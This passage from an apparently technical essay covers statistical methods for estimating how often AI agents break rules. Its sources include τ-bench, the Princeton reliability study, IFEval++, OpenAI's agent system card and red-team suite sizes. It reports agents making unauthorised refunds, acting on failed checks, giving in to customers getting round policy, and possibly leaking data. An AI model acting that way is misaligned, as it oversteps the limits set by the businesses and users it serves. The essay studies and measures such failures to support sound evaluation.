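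The last column gives the unbiased estimate of pass^20, which for 20 trials is the share of tasks the model passed every time. Li and colleagues published the shortcut estimate instead because the unbiased one is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, and so cannot distinguish between models on difficult tasks. The shortcut is reasonable for ranking weak models, but it overstates the reliability of the others. Their figure for GPT-5.4 is 30.6 per cent, although the model passed only 25.2 per cent of tasks every time. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5 per cent, equals the share of tasks it passed every time, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula. Using the unbiased estimate for every model avoids this inconsistency.

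Their data also give a rough idea of how often failure involves doing something unwanted. Of 121,680 trials by 12 models, 79,853 failed, and 43 per cent of those failures (28 per cent of all trials) left the database with a change that the task did not call for, such as a duplicate record or an edit to an unrelated record. Some of these changes would have broken a rule and others were only mistakes, but the published counts do not separate them.

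The gap between occasional and reliable success is sometimes narrower. *APIFlow-Bench* gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks. For leading models, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below average success, but for the small model GPT-5.4-mini it was 26.3 points below. On the 17 tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^3, at 78.8 per cent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks five times and found a larger gap, with only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passing every time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and five successes in a row are easier to achieve than 20.

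*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents hold back when they should. Its 97 tasks involve industrial quality control, where an analyst may take some steps only if an earlier check has passed. For example, if a gauge gives unreliable readings, the analyst should not go on to study their variation. At 40 decision points, the researchers prepared matching datasets, one in which the check passed and one in which it failed.

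Thirteen agents attempted each task three times. Depending on the agent, they succeeded at least once on 23 to 37 per cent of tasks and all three times on 10 to 29 per cent. In 18 tasks, the right response to a failed check was to switch to a different analysis. Eleven agents did not do this on all three attempts for any of these tasks, and the best agent did so for two.

At the matched decision points, agents took the right step 92 per cent of the time when the check had passed and 19 per cent of the time when it had failed. An overall average would hide this contrast, because the right decision is to continue in 248 of the benchmark's 300 cases. An agent that took the right step in all 248 but never held back in the other 52 would still get 83 per cent of its decisions right. A violation rate should be calculated over those 52 cases alone, because they are the only ones in which the agent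 could do something forbidden.

Even so, the 19 per cent is not quite a compliance rate, because the default prompt does not seem to have stated the prerequisites as rules, and the grader counted a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report did not use it. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47 per cent of the failed checks they reached (interval 31 to 61 per cent).

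In a follow-up experiment, Peng and colleagues wrote the prerequisites into the prompt. A DeepSeek model's accuracy at failed checks rose by 25 points to 44 per cent, with almost no loss elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra gained only 12 points, which could have been due to chance, and its accuracy at passed checks fell by 42 points.

### Does every step carry the same risk?

An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of complying with a rule at each step would get through 50 steps without a violation 95 per cent of the time and through 500 steps 61 per cent of the time. This calculation could be used to predict an agent's behaviour on long tasks from short tests, but only if the risk per step stays the same as the task goes on.

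The best-known argument about this concerns task success. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) studied data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. He suggested that an agent's hazard rate, meaning its chance of failing in the next minute of work if it has not failed yet, is roughly constant. Each agent would then have a half-life T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/T).

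Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For 80 per cent success, a task can be only about a third as long as the agent's half-life, falling to about a seventh for 90 per cent and a seventieth for 99 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the model predicts 80 per cent success on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes.

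Ord's simple explanation for the pattern is that a long task may be a series of smaller ones, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. That would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after new analyses fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard rate to change during a task. He concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail the further they get. If so, the half-life model is too pessimistic about very long tasks and too optimistic about short ones.

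However, the average hazard can fall even when the risk within each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10 per cent risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 1 per cent. The average risk at the first step is 5.5 per cent. After 20 steps, most attempts at the risky tasks have already failed, so the average risk among the surviving attempts is 2.2 per cent. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

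Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that researchers cannot tell from success rates on tasks of different lengths whether the hazard changes during a task, however accurately they measure those rates, and shows how repeated trials can help. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of the same risk. If the hazard falls during a task, succeeding at the two-hour task is more likely, because its second hour is safer than its first. If the hazard rises, it is less likely. Researchers can therefore compare pass^2 at one length with average success at double that length.

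When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five leading models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the results suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models when Zhao used all suitable tasks, but for none of them when he used only tasks whose length had been measured by timing people rather than estimated. Another analysis of the same data, which Zhao cites, found that the tasks agents have a 50 per cent chance of completing four times in a row are about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than those they have a 50 per cent chance of completing once. A constant hazard would make them four times shorter.

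The test is seriously limited because METR never ran the same task at two different lengths. Zhao therefore has to assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. But the two-hour task may be disproportionately difficult from the start, which would produce the same numbers as a rising hazard. Zhao recommends running repeated trials on longer and shorter versions of the same task.

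In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the logs of failed runs and trace 95 failures by teams of agents to the earliest error that led to each. The median error came 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible after another 67 per cent of the run.

This is only weak evidence that the risk is highest at the start. The study recorded only the earliest error in each run. Even if the risk were constant, the first error in a failed run with three or four errors would typically come 16 to 21 per cent of the way through. The study also left out successful runs, so it cannot give a hazard rate.

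It does cast doubt on the assumption that steps are independent. In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. The agents kept using the mistaken belief or plan in later steps. If an agent wrongly concludes at step 10 that a manager has approved all refunds, it may break the refund rule at every later opportunity. A calculation that treats each refund as independent will then give the wrong distribution of violations.

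All of this evidence concerns failed tasks rather than broken rules. The most direct evidence on rules is Gamage's formatting study, in which one model broke a ban on bullet points more often as the conversation went on. Testers who had stopped at the fifth turn and assumed a constant violation rate would have underestimated the rate at the sixteenth by more than half. A study of one model and one rule cannot show how common such a rise is, but it does show that testers cannot safely assume a constant rate. To measure how often an agent breaks a rule in 500-step tasks, testers should run 500-step trials and record the step at which each violation occurs.

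## Consistent behaviour is not the same as correct behaviour

An agent that pays out every unapproved refund is perfectly consistent, and testers who run it 100 times will count 100 violations. The proposal to measure violation rates is based on the premise that agents are less predictable than this, and that the same agent sometimes follows a rule and sometimes breaks it. Testers can check this premise with the tools psychologists use to measure how repeatable a result is, but those tools do not show whether the repeated behaviour is correct.

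Psychologists and engineers mean different things by "reliability". Livingston's *Test Reliability* (2018) defines the reliability of a psychological test as how consistent its scores are across occasions, editions of the test and raters. Rabanser and colleagues explain that in engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. The refund agent is perfectly reliable by Livingston's definition but completely unreliable by the engineering one.

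To use the engineering definition, engineers must know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will operate in. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify these for AI agents in general, so they present their own measures as a working substitute. Specifying them is easier for a single rule, such as the refund rule, which makes it fairly clear what counts as a failure. A shop can also count its own refund requests. Only the conditions remain hard to specify, because the shop's software, its customers and the model all change.

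### What counts as a repetition

In psychometrics, a person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of a test. Measurement error is the gap between that average and their score on one occasion. For an agent in a single scenario, the true score is the probability that a trial contains a violation.

The name is slightly misleading, because the average includes any mistake that recurs in every repetition. Lee and Harris point out in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2025) that such bias can reduce a test's validity (how well it measures what it is supposed to) without affecting its reliability.

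τ-bench provides an example. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose and almost all the agents scored better on safety, but consistency did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key turns correct behaviour into a recorded failure in every trial, so repeating the trial cannot expose the error.

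Lee and Harris also stress that no definition of a repetition is universally correct. Testers have to decide what may change between repetitions, and the standard measures differ mainly in that choice.

| Measure | With people | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The same questions on another occasion | The same scenario in a fresh trial |
| Parallel forms | An equivalent set of questions | The same rule and request in other words |
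| Internal consistency | Agreement between questions in one sitting | Agreement between scenarios that test one rule, with one trial each |
| Intraclass correlation | The share of variance that comes from differences between people rather than between repetitions | The share that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between trials |
| Generalizability theory | Separate estimates of the error from questions, occasions and raters | Separate estimates for scenarios, trials, wordings, graders and agent programs |

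Retesting works better with agents than with people, who may remember the questions. Internal consistency, usually measured with coefficient alpha, has the same weakness for both. Lee and Harris warn that because alpha needs only one sitting, it ignores variation between occasions and tends to overstate reliability. Likewise, running each benchmark scenario once doesn't measure how much an agent varies from run to run.

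Psychologists usually summarise reliability as a coefficient, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the people tested. The coefficient therefore depends on who takes the test. If a test measures agents' violation rates with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the coefficient is 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96. If the agents are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point, it drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, although the test is just as precise. Someone deciding whether to deploy one particular agent should therefore look at the standard error, which, as Lee and Harris note, depends much less on which agents are tested.

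### Variation within and between scenarios

Suppose the failures of agents C and D, from the comparison of averages above, were violations. C would break the rule in 10 per cent of trials on every scenario, while D would break it every time on one scenario in ten and never on the others. The premise that agents vary under the same rule would then hold within each scenario for C but not for D.

The intraclass correlation distinguishes C from D. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for agents as the proportion of total variance that comes from differences between tasks, so it is 0 for C and 1 for D. An agent that always breaks the rule on half of its scenarios and never on the other half also gets 1, so a high value doesn't mean the agent is good at following the rule. For an agent that never breaks the rule, the correlation is undefined because its results don't vary.

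Whether testers should add scenarios or trials depends on the same two kinds of variation. Milletarì and Kundu show how to combine these kinds of variation in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Their derivation uses success rates but applies equally well to violation rates. Testers draw M scenarios at random from those the agent will face and run N trials on each.

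1. In a scenario where the agent breaks the rule with probability v, the result of one trial has variance v(1 − v). The average of N independent trials has variance v(1 − v)/N.
2. Let W be the average of v(1 − v) over all scenarios. Averaging the results of M scenarios divides the variance by M again, so chance differences between trials contribute W/(N × M).
3. Even if the testers knew v exactly for each scenario, their average would depend on which scenarios they had drawn. If v has variance B across all scenarios, this contributes B/M.
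4. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up:

Var(mean) = (B + W/N) / M

An agent that always complies in 90 per cent of scenarios and breaks the rule half the time in the other 10 per cent has an overall violation rate of 5 per cent, with B at 0.0225 and W at 0.025. Testers with 1,000 trials could divide them in several ways.

| Scenarios | Trials on each | Standard error of the violation rate |
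|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |

With ten scenarios, the standard error is almost as large as the failure rate. The test has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no risky scenario, in which case none of the 1,000 trials would fail.

If the total number of trials is fixed, W/(N × M) is the same however testers divide them among scenarios, so using more scenarios never makes the estimate less precise. If every scenario carries the same risk, B is zero and the number of scenarios makes no difference. For example, if the agent above had a 5 per cent chance of a violation in every scenario, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points in all three rows.

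When scenarios are expensive to write, running more trials of each one can be a better use of the budget than writing more scenarios. If writing a scenario costs as much as running 100 trials, the most precise test of this agent for a given budget has about ten trials per scenario. Some repetition is also necessary to estimate B and W separately. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks graded by a language model, and uses three runs per item because noise cannot be estimated from a single run.

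A common mistake is to treat every trial as a new scenario. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each, where the agent's chance of success on each task could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average success rate was 48 per cent, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 trials as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which made the estimate look about three times as precise as it was. That smaller error would keep shrinking with every extra trial, even though the test still covered only 20 tasks.

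These calculations apply if testers want to know how the agent will perform on scenarios outside the test. If they care only about the tested scenarios, B no longer matters, and enough trials can make the estimate as precise as they like. More trials cannot correct for scenarios that do not resemble real use.

### Graders, programs and benchmarks also vary

Generalizability theory extends this approach to other sources of variation. The model in *Ask Which, Not How Good* has separate terms for the system tested, the item, the judge, the repetition and their combinations. If a judge tends to favour one system's style on every item, the resulting error can be reduced by adding judges but not by adding items.

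The same applies to the program that runs the model. One agent may beat another only in a particular program, and running thousands more tasks in that program would confirm its lead there without showing whether it holds in others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) therefore argues that reliability depends on the benchmark and on what testers are comparing, how widely they want to generalise and how they design the test.

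One such analysis, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), casts doubt on the idea of an overall safety score. It examined whether models would keep their relative positions if testers changed the surrounding program or the safety benchmark, using four of each. The coefficient was 0.25, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 0 to 0.88, a range from useless to very good. About 59 per cent of the random variance came from the combination of model and benchmark, so a model could look relatively safe on one benchmark and relatively unsafe on another. The paper concludes that the data do not support using a single combined score in deployment decisions. A refund rule therefore needs its own test, because a good result on a different rule may not carry over.

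### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 are missing. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to browse the web, read files and run calculations. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

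They repeated the tasks with reworded requests, with changed data formats, and with faults injected into a fifth of the tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o to check the logs for violations. They calculated twelve metrics from these data.

| Quality | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result; same kinds of action; same order of actions; same use of time and money |
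| Robustness | Success despite tool faults; despite changed data formats; despite reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the average success rate; whether it is higher for successes than for failures; a Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

Accuracy climbed steadily over two years of releases, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. On the hardest GAIA questions, some models became more consistent, probably because they failed every time.

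In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, agents coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but models differed widely in how well they handled reworded requests. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found almost the reverse on three other benchmarks, where agents that were robust to rewording were brittle when the structure of the task changed. This may be because Raj and colleagues made more drastic changes, such as moving the description of a programming problem into a mock issue tracker that the agent had to query, whereas Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and reformatted dates. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only some of those that agents meet in practice.

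Raj and colleagues also offer a statistical test that starts from the hypothesis that an agent is perfectly consistent. A single pair of differing outputs refutes that hypothesis, so the size of the inconsistency is more informative than the test result.

### A perfect score for always failing

The Princeton measure of outcome consistency for a task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task gets 1 if the agent succeeded five times or never, 0.36 if it succeeded four times or once, and 0.04 if it succeeded three times or twice. The formula also has a simple interpretation. Two independent runs with success probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the consistency score is twice this probability minus one.

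The formula for outcome consistency treats success and failure alike, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. In the results table of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on only 16.7 per cent of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, and only the four most accurate agents scored higher. An agent with 50.3 per cent accuracy got 0.55, the lowest score of all. The least accurate agent also broke rules more often than any other, with violations in a third of its tasks.

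The researchers designed the score this way to separate consistency from capability. They argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, which is the advantage D had over C. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but the score is no substitute for a success rate or a violation rate.

Princeton's *Methodology* page gives an earlier, much harsher version of the formula. It compared two estimates of the variance that differ by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs, so any task with mixed results scored below zero and the program raised its score to zero. The overall score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers noticed the error, and the team corrected it for the final paper.

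The corrected formula still gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. A task on which the agent succeeds half the time should get 0, but with five runs it gets 0.2 on average, because the results are sometimes lopsided by chance. Princeton says the score is meant to describe the observed runs rather than estimate what would happen in others, but someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs that estimate.

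If the formula were applied to compliance instead of success, rare violations would barely change the score. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 per cent of trials on every scenario would get 0.960, and one that breaks it in 0.1 per cent would get 0.996. That tenfold difference in violation rates matters greatly to a company that handles thousands of refunds. An agent that breaks the rule in 99 per cent of trials would also get 0.960.

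### Violations and the overall score

GPT-4o checked the τ-bench logs for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and cases where the agent gave in to customers trying to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. In the tracker's table, the share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67 to 99 per cent. These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers list as a limitation.

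They describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but their scoring method makes this less reassuring. GPT-4o rated errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions labelled 6 to 8 "high". When the researchers converted the ratings into weights, they counted that range as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Even on this lenient scale, the tracker's figures imply an average weight above 0.5 for nine of the 15 agents.

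The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out so that an average cannot hide rare disasters, and propose treating it as a hard constraint instead. Their data support this choice. The agent with violations in a third of its tasks still has a safety score of 0.77, because the score weights violations by severity. Including safety as a fourth equal component would have raised the agent's overall score from 0.69 to 0.71.

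Leaving safety out of the overall score is also a problem, because the score then doesn't reflect violations. The agents in second and third place score 0.86 and 0.85, but the second-place agent committed violations in 6 per cent of tasks and the third-place agent in 1 per cent. A company choosing between these two by overall score would pick the one with about six times the violation rate.

Rabanser and colleagues also reply to two objections. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. They agree that an agent with 100 per cent accuracy is trivially consistent, but point out that current agents are far from this, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

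The reply is convincing for task success but weaker for rules that agents rarely break. If an agent's average violation rate is 1 per cent, its consistency score must be between 0.96 and 1, whether the violations are spread evenly across scenarios or concentrated in a few. The score therefore adds almost no information beyond the violation rate. The intraclass correlation is a better measure of how concentrated the violations are.

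The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different approaches may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight or leave out any metric. For most rules, it makes sense to leave out the metrics that compare sequences of actions. A refund agent can look up the purchase before or after greeting the customer, as long as it never pays without approval. If a rule prescribes a sequence, such as checking a customer's identity before opening the account, testers should check for that sequence directly, because an agent that always opened the account first would still get full marks for repeating its sequence.

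### Rewording as a parallel-forms test

The Princeton results on consistency are about task success. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether models follow instructions consistently. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 requests with formatting rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They added nine variants of each request: three rephrasings, three with an extra instruction and three with a slightly different rule or task. They then tested 46 models on the expanded set, IFEval++. Their main measure, reliable@10, is the share of requests for which a model gets all ten versions right.

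GPT-5, now an old model, did best.

| Versions that GPT-5 had to get right | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The original | 95.9% |
| The original and three rephrasings | 90.4% |
| The original and three versions with a different rule or task | 88.7% |
| The original and three versions with an extra instruction | 86.5% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1 per cent of the time, it would have got all ten right for only 66 per cent of requests. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain requests, though less completely than agent D's. Weaker models' scores fell further, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's dropping from 61.6 to 27.9 per cent. Rankings also changed. Gemma-3-IT-27B rose from 17th to 7th among the 26 open models, so a model's score on the original requests imperfectly predicted how well it handled the variants.

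Parallel forms in the psychometric sense must be equally difficult, and only the rephrasings come close to this. An extra instruction gives the model more to do, and a different rule may be harder to follow. In a small experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many responses fail. The drop from 95.9 to 78.4 per cent therefore combines inconsistency with added difficulty. The drop to 90.4 per cent with rephrasings alone is a fairer measure of sensitivity to wording. For 5.5 per cent of requests, GPT-5 followed the rule as originally worded but broke it in at least one of three rephrasings.

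Even this figure may overstate the effect of wording. Dong and colleagues generated one response per version, so some of the failures could be run-to-run variation that would also have appeared if they had sent the original request four times. Testers can separate the two effects by running the original wording four times and comparing its pass^4 with the share of requests for which the model gets all four wordings right. If the two figures are equal, rewording adds nothing to the variation between trials. If the share for the four wordings is much lower, a violation rate measured with one wording will be too low for users who phrase requests their own way.

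## How many clean trials show that violations are rare

A test without a single violation limits how high an agent's violation rate could plausibly be, but it does not prove that the rate is zero. The argument's third premise is that repeated trials allow testers to estimate the rate. This is easy for rates of several per cent, but takes thousands of trials for the much lower rates that a shop or a bank would want.

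### The upper bound after a clean result

At a violation rate of v, the probability of no violation in n independent trials is, as before, (1 − v)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − v)^n = 0.05

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 clean trials, the bound is 2.95 per cent. For small v, (1 − v)^n is close to e^(−nv), which equals 0.05 when nv is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Solving the equation for n instead gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a given bound.

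| Violation rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The same formula works per opportunity, but then n counts only opportunities.

The 95 per cent confidence means that software with a failure rate worse than the bound has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It is not the probability that the agent is safe. If a company gave 299 trials to each of 100 agents that all break the rule 1 per cent of the time, about five of them would pass every trial.

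The shop with 1,000 unapproved refund requests a year needed a violation rate of about 1 in 19,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of a year without a wrong payment. Showing that its agent is this good would take about 58,400 clean trials, or 58 years' worth of requests.

### Eight out of eight

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a safety report on an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and read a user's files. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks where it had a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and reported "8 / 8 tests passed".

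The upper bound on the failure rate after eight clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31 per cent. An agent that leaked data in one out of ten such tasks would have a 43 per cent chance of passing all eight. The test could still detect frequent leaks, since an agent that leaked data half the time would have only a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

The 31 per cent is not an estimate of how often the agent leaks data. OpenAI picked risky tasks, so the agent probably leaks data less often on ordinary ones. Using eight different tasks was also better than running one task eight times, but the result cannot support a claim that leaks are rare.

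The same document reports ten passes out of ten for refusing to make important decisions, such as those about housing or jobs, from highly sensitive personal data. The true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 per cent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the same figure for an agent whose actions a person has approved ten times in a row. It also gives an 8.3 per cent chance that the eleventh action fails, if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. That figure is an average over all the rates the agent might have, while 25.9 per cent is the highest rate that ten clean trials cannot rule out.

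The bootstrap, a common method for estimating uncertainty, gives no useful bound when every trial is a pass. It draws new samples from the observed results, so if all eight results are passes, every new sample also contains eight passes, and the interval shrinks to exactly 100 per cent. OpenAI, which uses the bootstrap for its capability tests, warns that the method can produce intervals that are too narrow when pass rates are near 0 or 100 per cent.

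### When some trials contain violations

If testers find k violations in n trials, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have had a 5 per cent chance. It is the value of v that solves

Σ C(n, i) vⁱ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k

This is the upper end of an exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean result. The customer-service agent that paid out unapproved refunds in 5 of 100 trials has an upper bound of 10.2 per cent per trial, about twice its observed rate.

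A test can continue after a violation, but it then needs more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of controllers trained by trial and error, gives the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The last column of the table below applies the same method to a stricter target.

| Violations found | Trials to show a rate below 5% (90% confidence) | Trials to show a rate below 1% (95% confidence) |
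|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |

Short tests also often fail good agents. An agent with a violation rate of 1 in 200, half the permitted 1 in 100, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a violation. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 5,800. Testers who expect an agent to be only slightly better than the requirement should plan a larger test that allows a few violations.

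### What red-team suites are large enough to show

Developers often test models with red-team suites, which are collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful or forbidden responses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared the sizes of eight suites with the number of clean trials needed to rule out a given violation rate. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts, so none reaches the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The table covers five of the eight suites.

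| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

The figures are based only on the number of prompts, not on what the prompts test. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too often, so a clean result on either would not be evidence about harmful responses.

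Kaur does not dismiss such suites. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, and a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. A clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One harmful response in 520 also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1 per cent rate would typically produce five. In a single trial, however, a violation favours the higher rate, as agents A and B showed, because one violation is far more than either rate predicts.

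Comparing two models' failure rates takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model's harm rate is half the old model's 1 per cent, developers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. Developers often leave out the counts behind their results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

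### Trials that repeat the same scenarios

A developer could run AdvBench's 520 prompts six times each and see no violations. Using those 3,120 trials to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 would treat every trial as a new scenario, which is the mistake that Milletarì and Kundu's simulation illustrated.

The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation, written here as r, which is B/(B + W) in the notation used earlier. With m trials on each scenario, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if all n trials were independent. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing by it gives the effective number of trials:

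effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 100 scenarios run ten times each at r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 1,000 trials count as about 182 independent trials.

| How testers divide 1,000 trials | Effective trials at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios, once each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 scenarios, 10 times each | 526 | 182 | 100 |
| 10 scenarios, 100 times each | 92 | 20 | 10 |

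A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. The agent that always complied in 90 per cent of scenarios and broke the rule half the time in the rest has an r of 0.47. At r = 0.5, six runs of AdvBench would count as 891 independent trials, and a clean result could not rule out violation rates up to 0.34 per cent.

Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the exact formula, because the design effect describes variance and the formula requires a whole number of independent trials. The beta-binomial model is a better method. It assumes that each scenario has its own violation rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 1,000 clean trials on 100 scenarios at r = 0.5, it gives an upper bound of 1.0 per cent. Using the effective number of 182 in the exact formula gives 1.6 per cent, and treating all 1,000 trials as independent gives 0.3 per cent.

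Testers cannot estimate r from a clean result, because identical results have no variance to divide. They have to use a value from similar tests that did contain violations, or assume the worst case and count each scenario once. In the example, the worst case gives 100 effective trials and an upper bound of 2.95 per cent.

Testers also have to say what they counted, for example prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model that gave a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The exact two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful. If it counted a prompt whenever at least one response was harmful, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 per cent.

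### Rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

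Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They showed that, for someone with no prior opinion about a program, a period without failures gives only an even chance of another period of the same length without one. The equivalent formula for trials, if every violation rate was equally likely beforehand, is

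probability that the next m uses are clean = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, the shop would have about a 50 per cent chance of a clean year. For a 95 per cent chance, it would need about 19,000 clean trials. This is fewer than the 58,400 calculated earlier because the formula averages over all possible rates instead of using the highest plausible one.

Neither pair of researchers found an existing method that solved the problem. One method was to fix each fault as testing exposed it and extrapolate the improvement. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini present, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The common faults had shown up first, and the rare ones that remained took longer to find, while fixing each one helped less. A repair can also introduce a new fault,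 so only a long run without failures afterwards can show that it worked. Similarly, if testers edit an agent's prompt after a violation, only a long run without violations can show that the edit worked.

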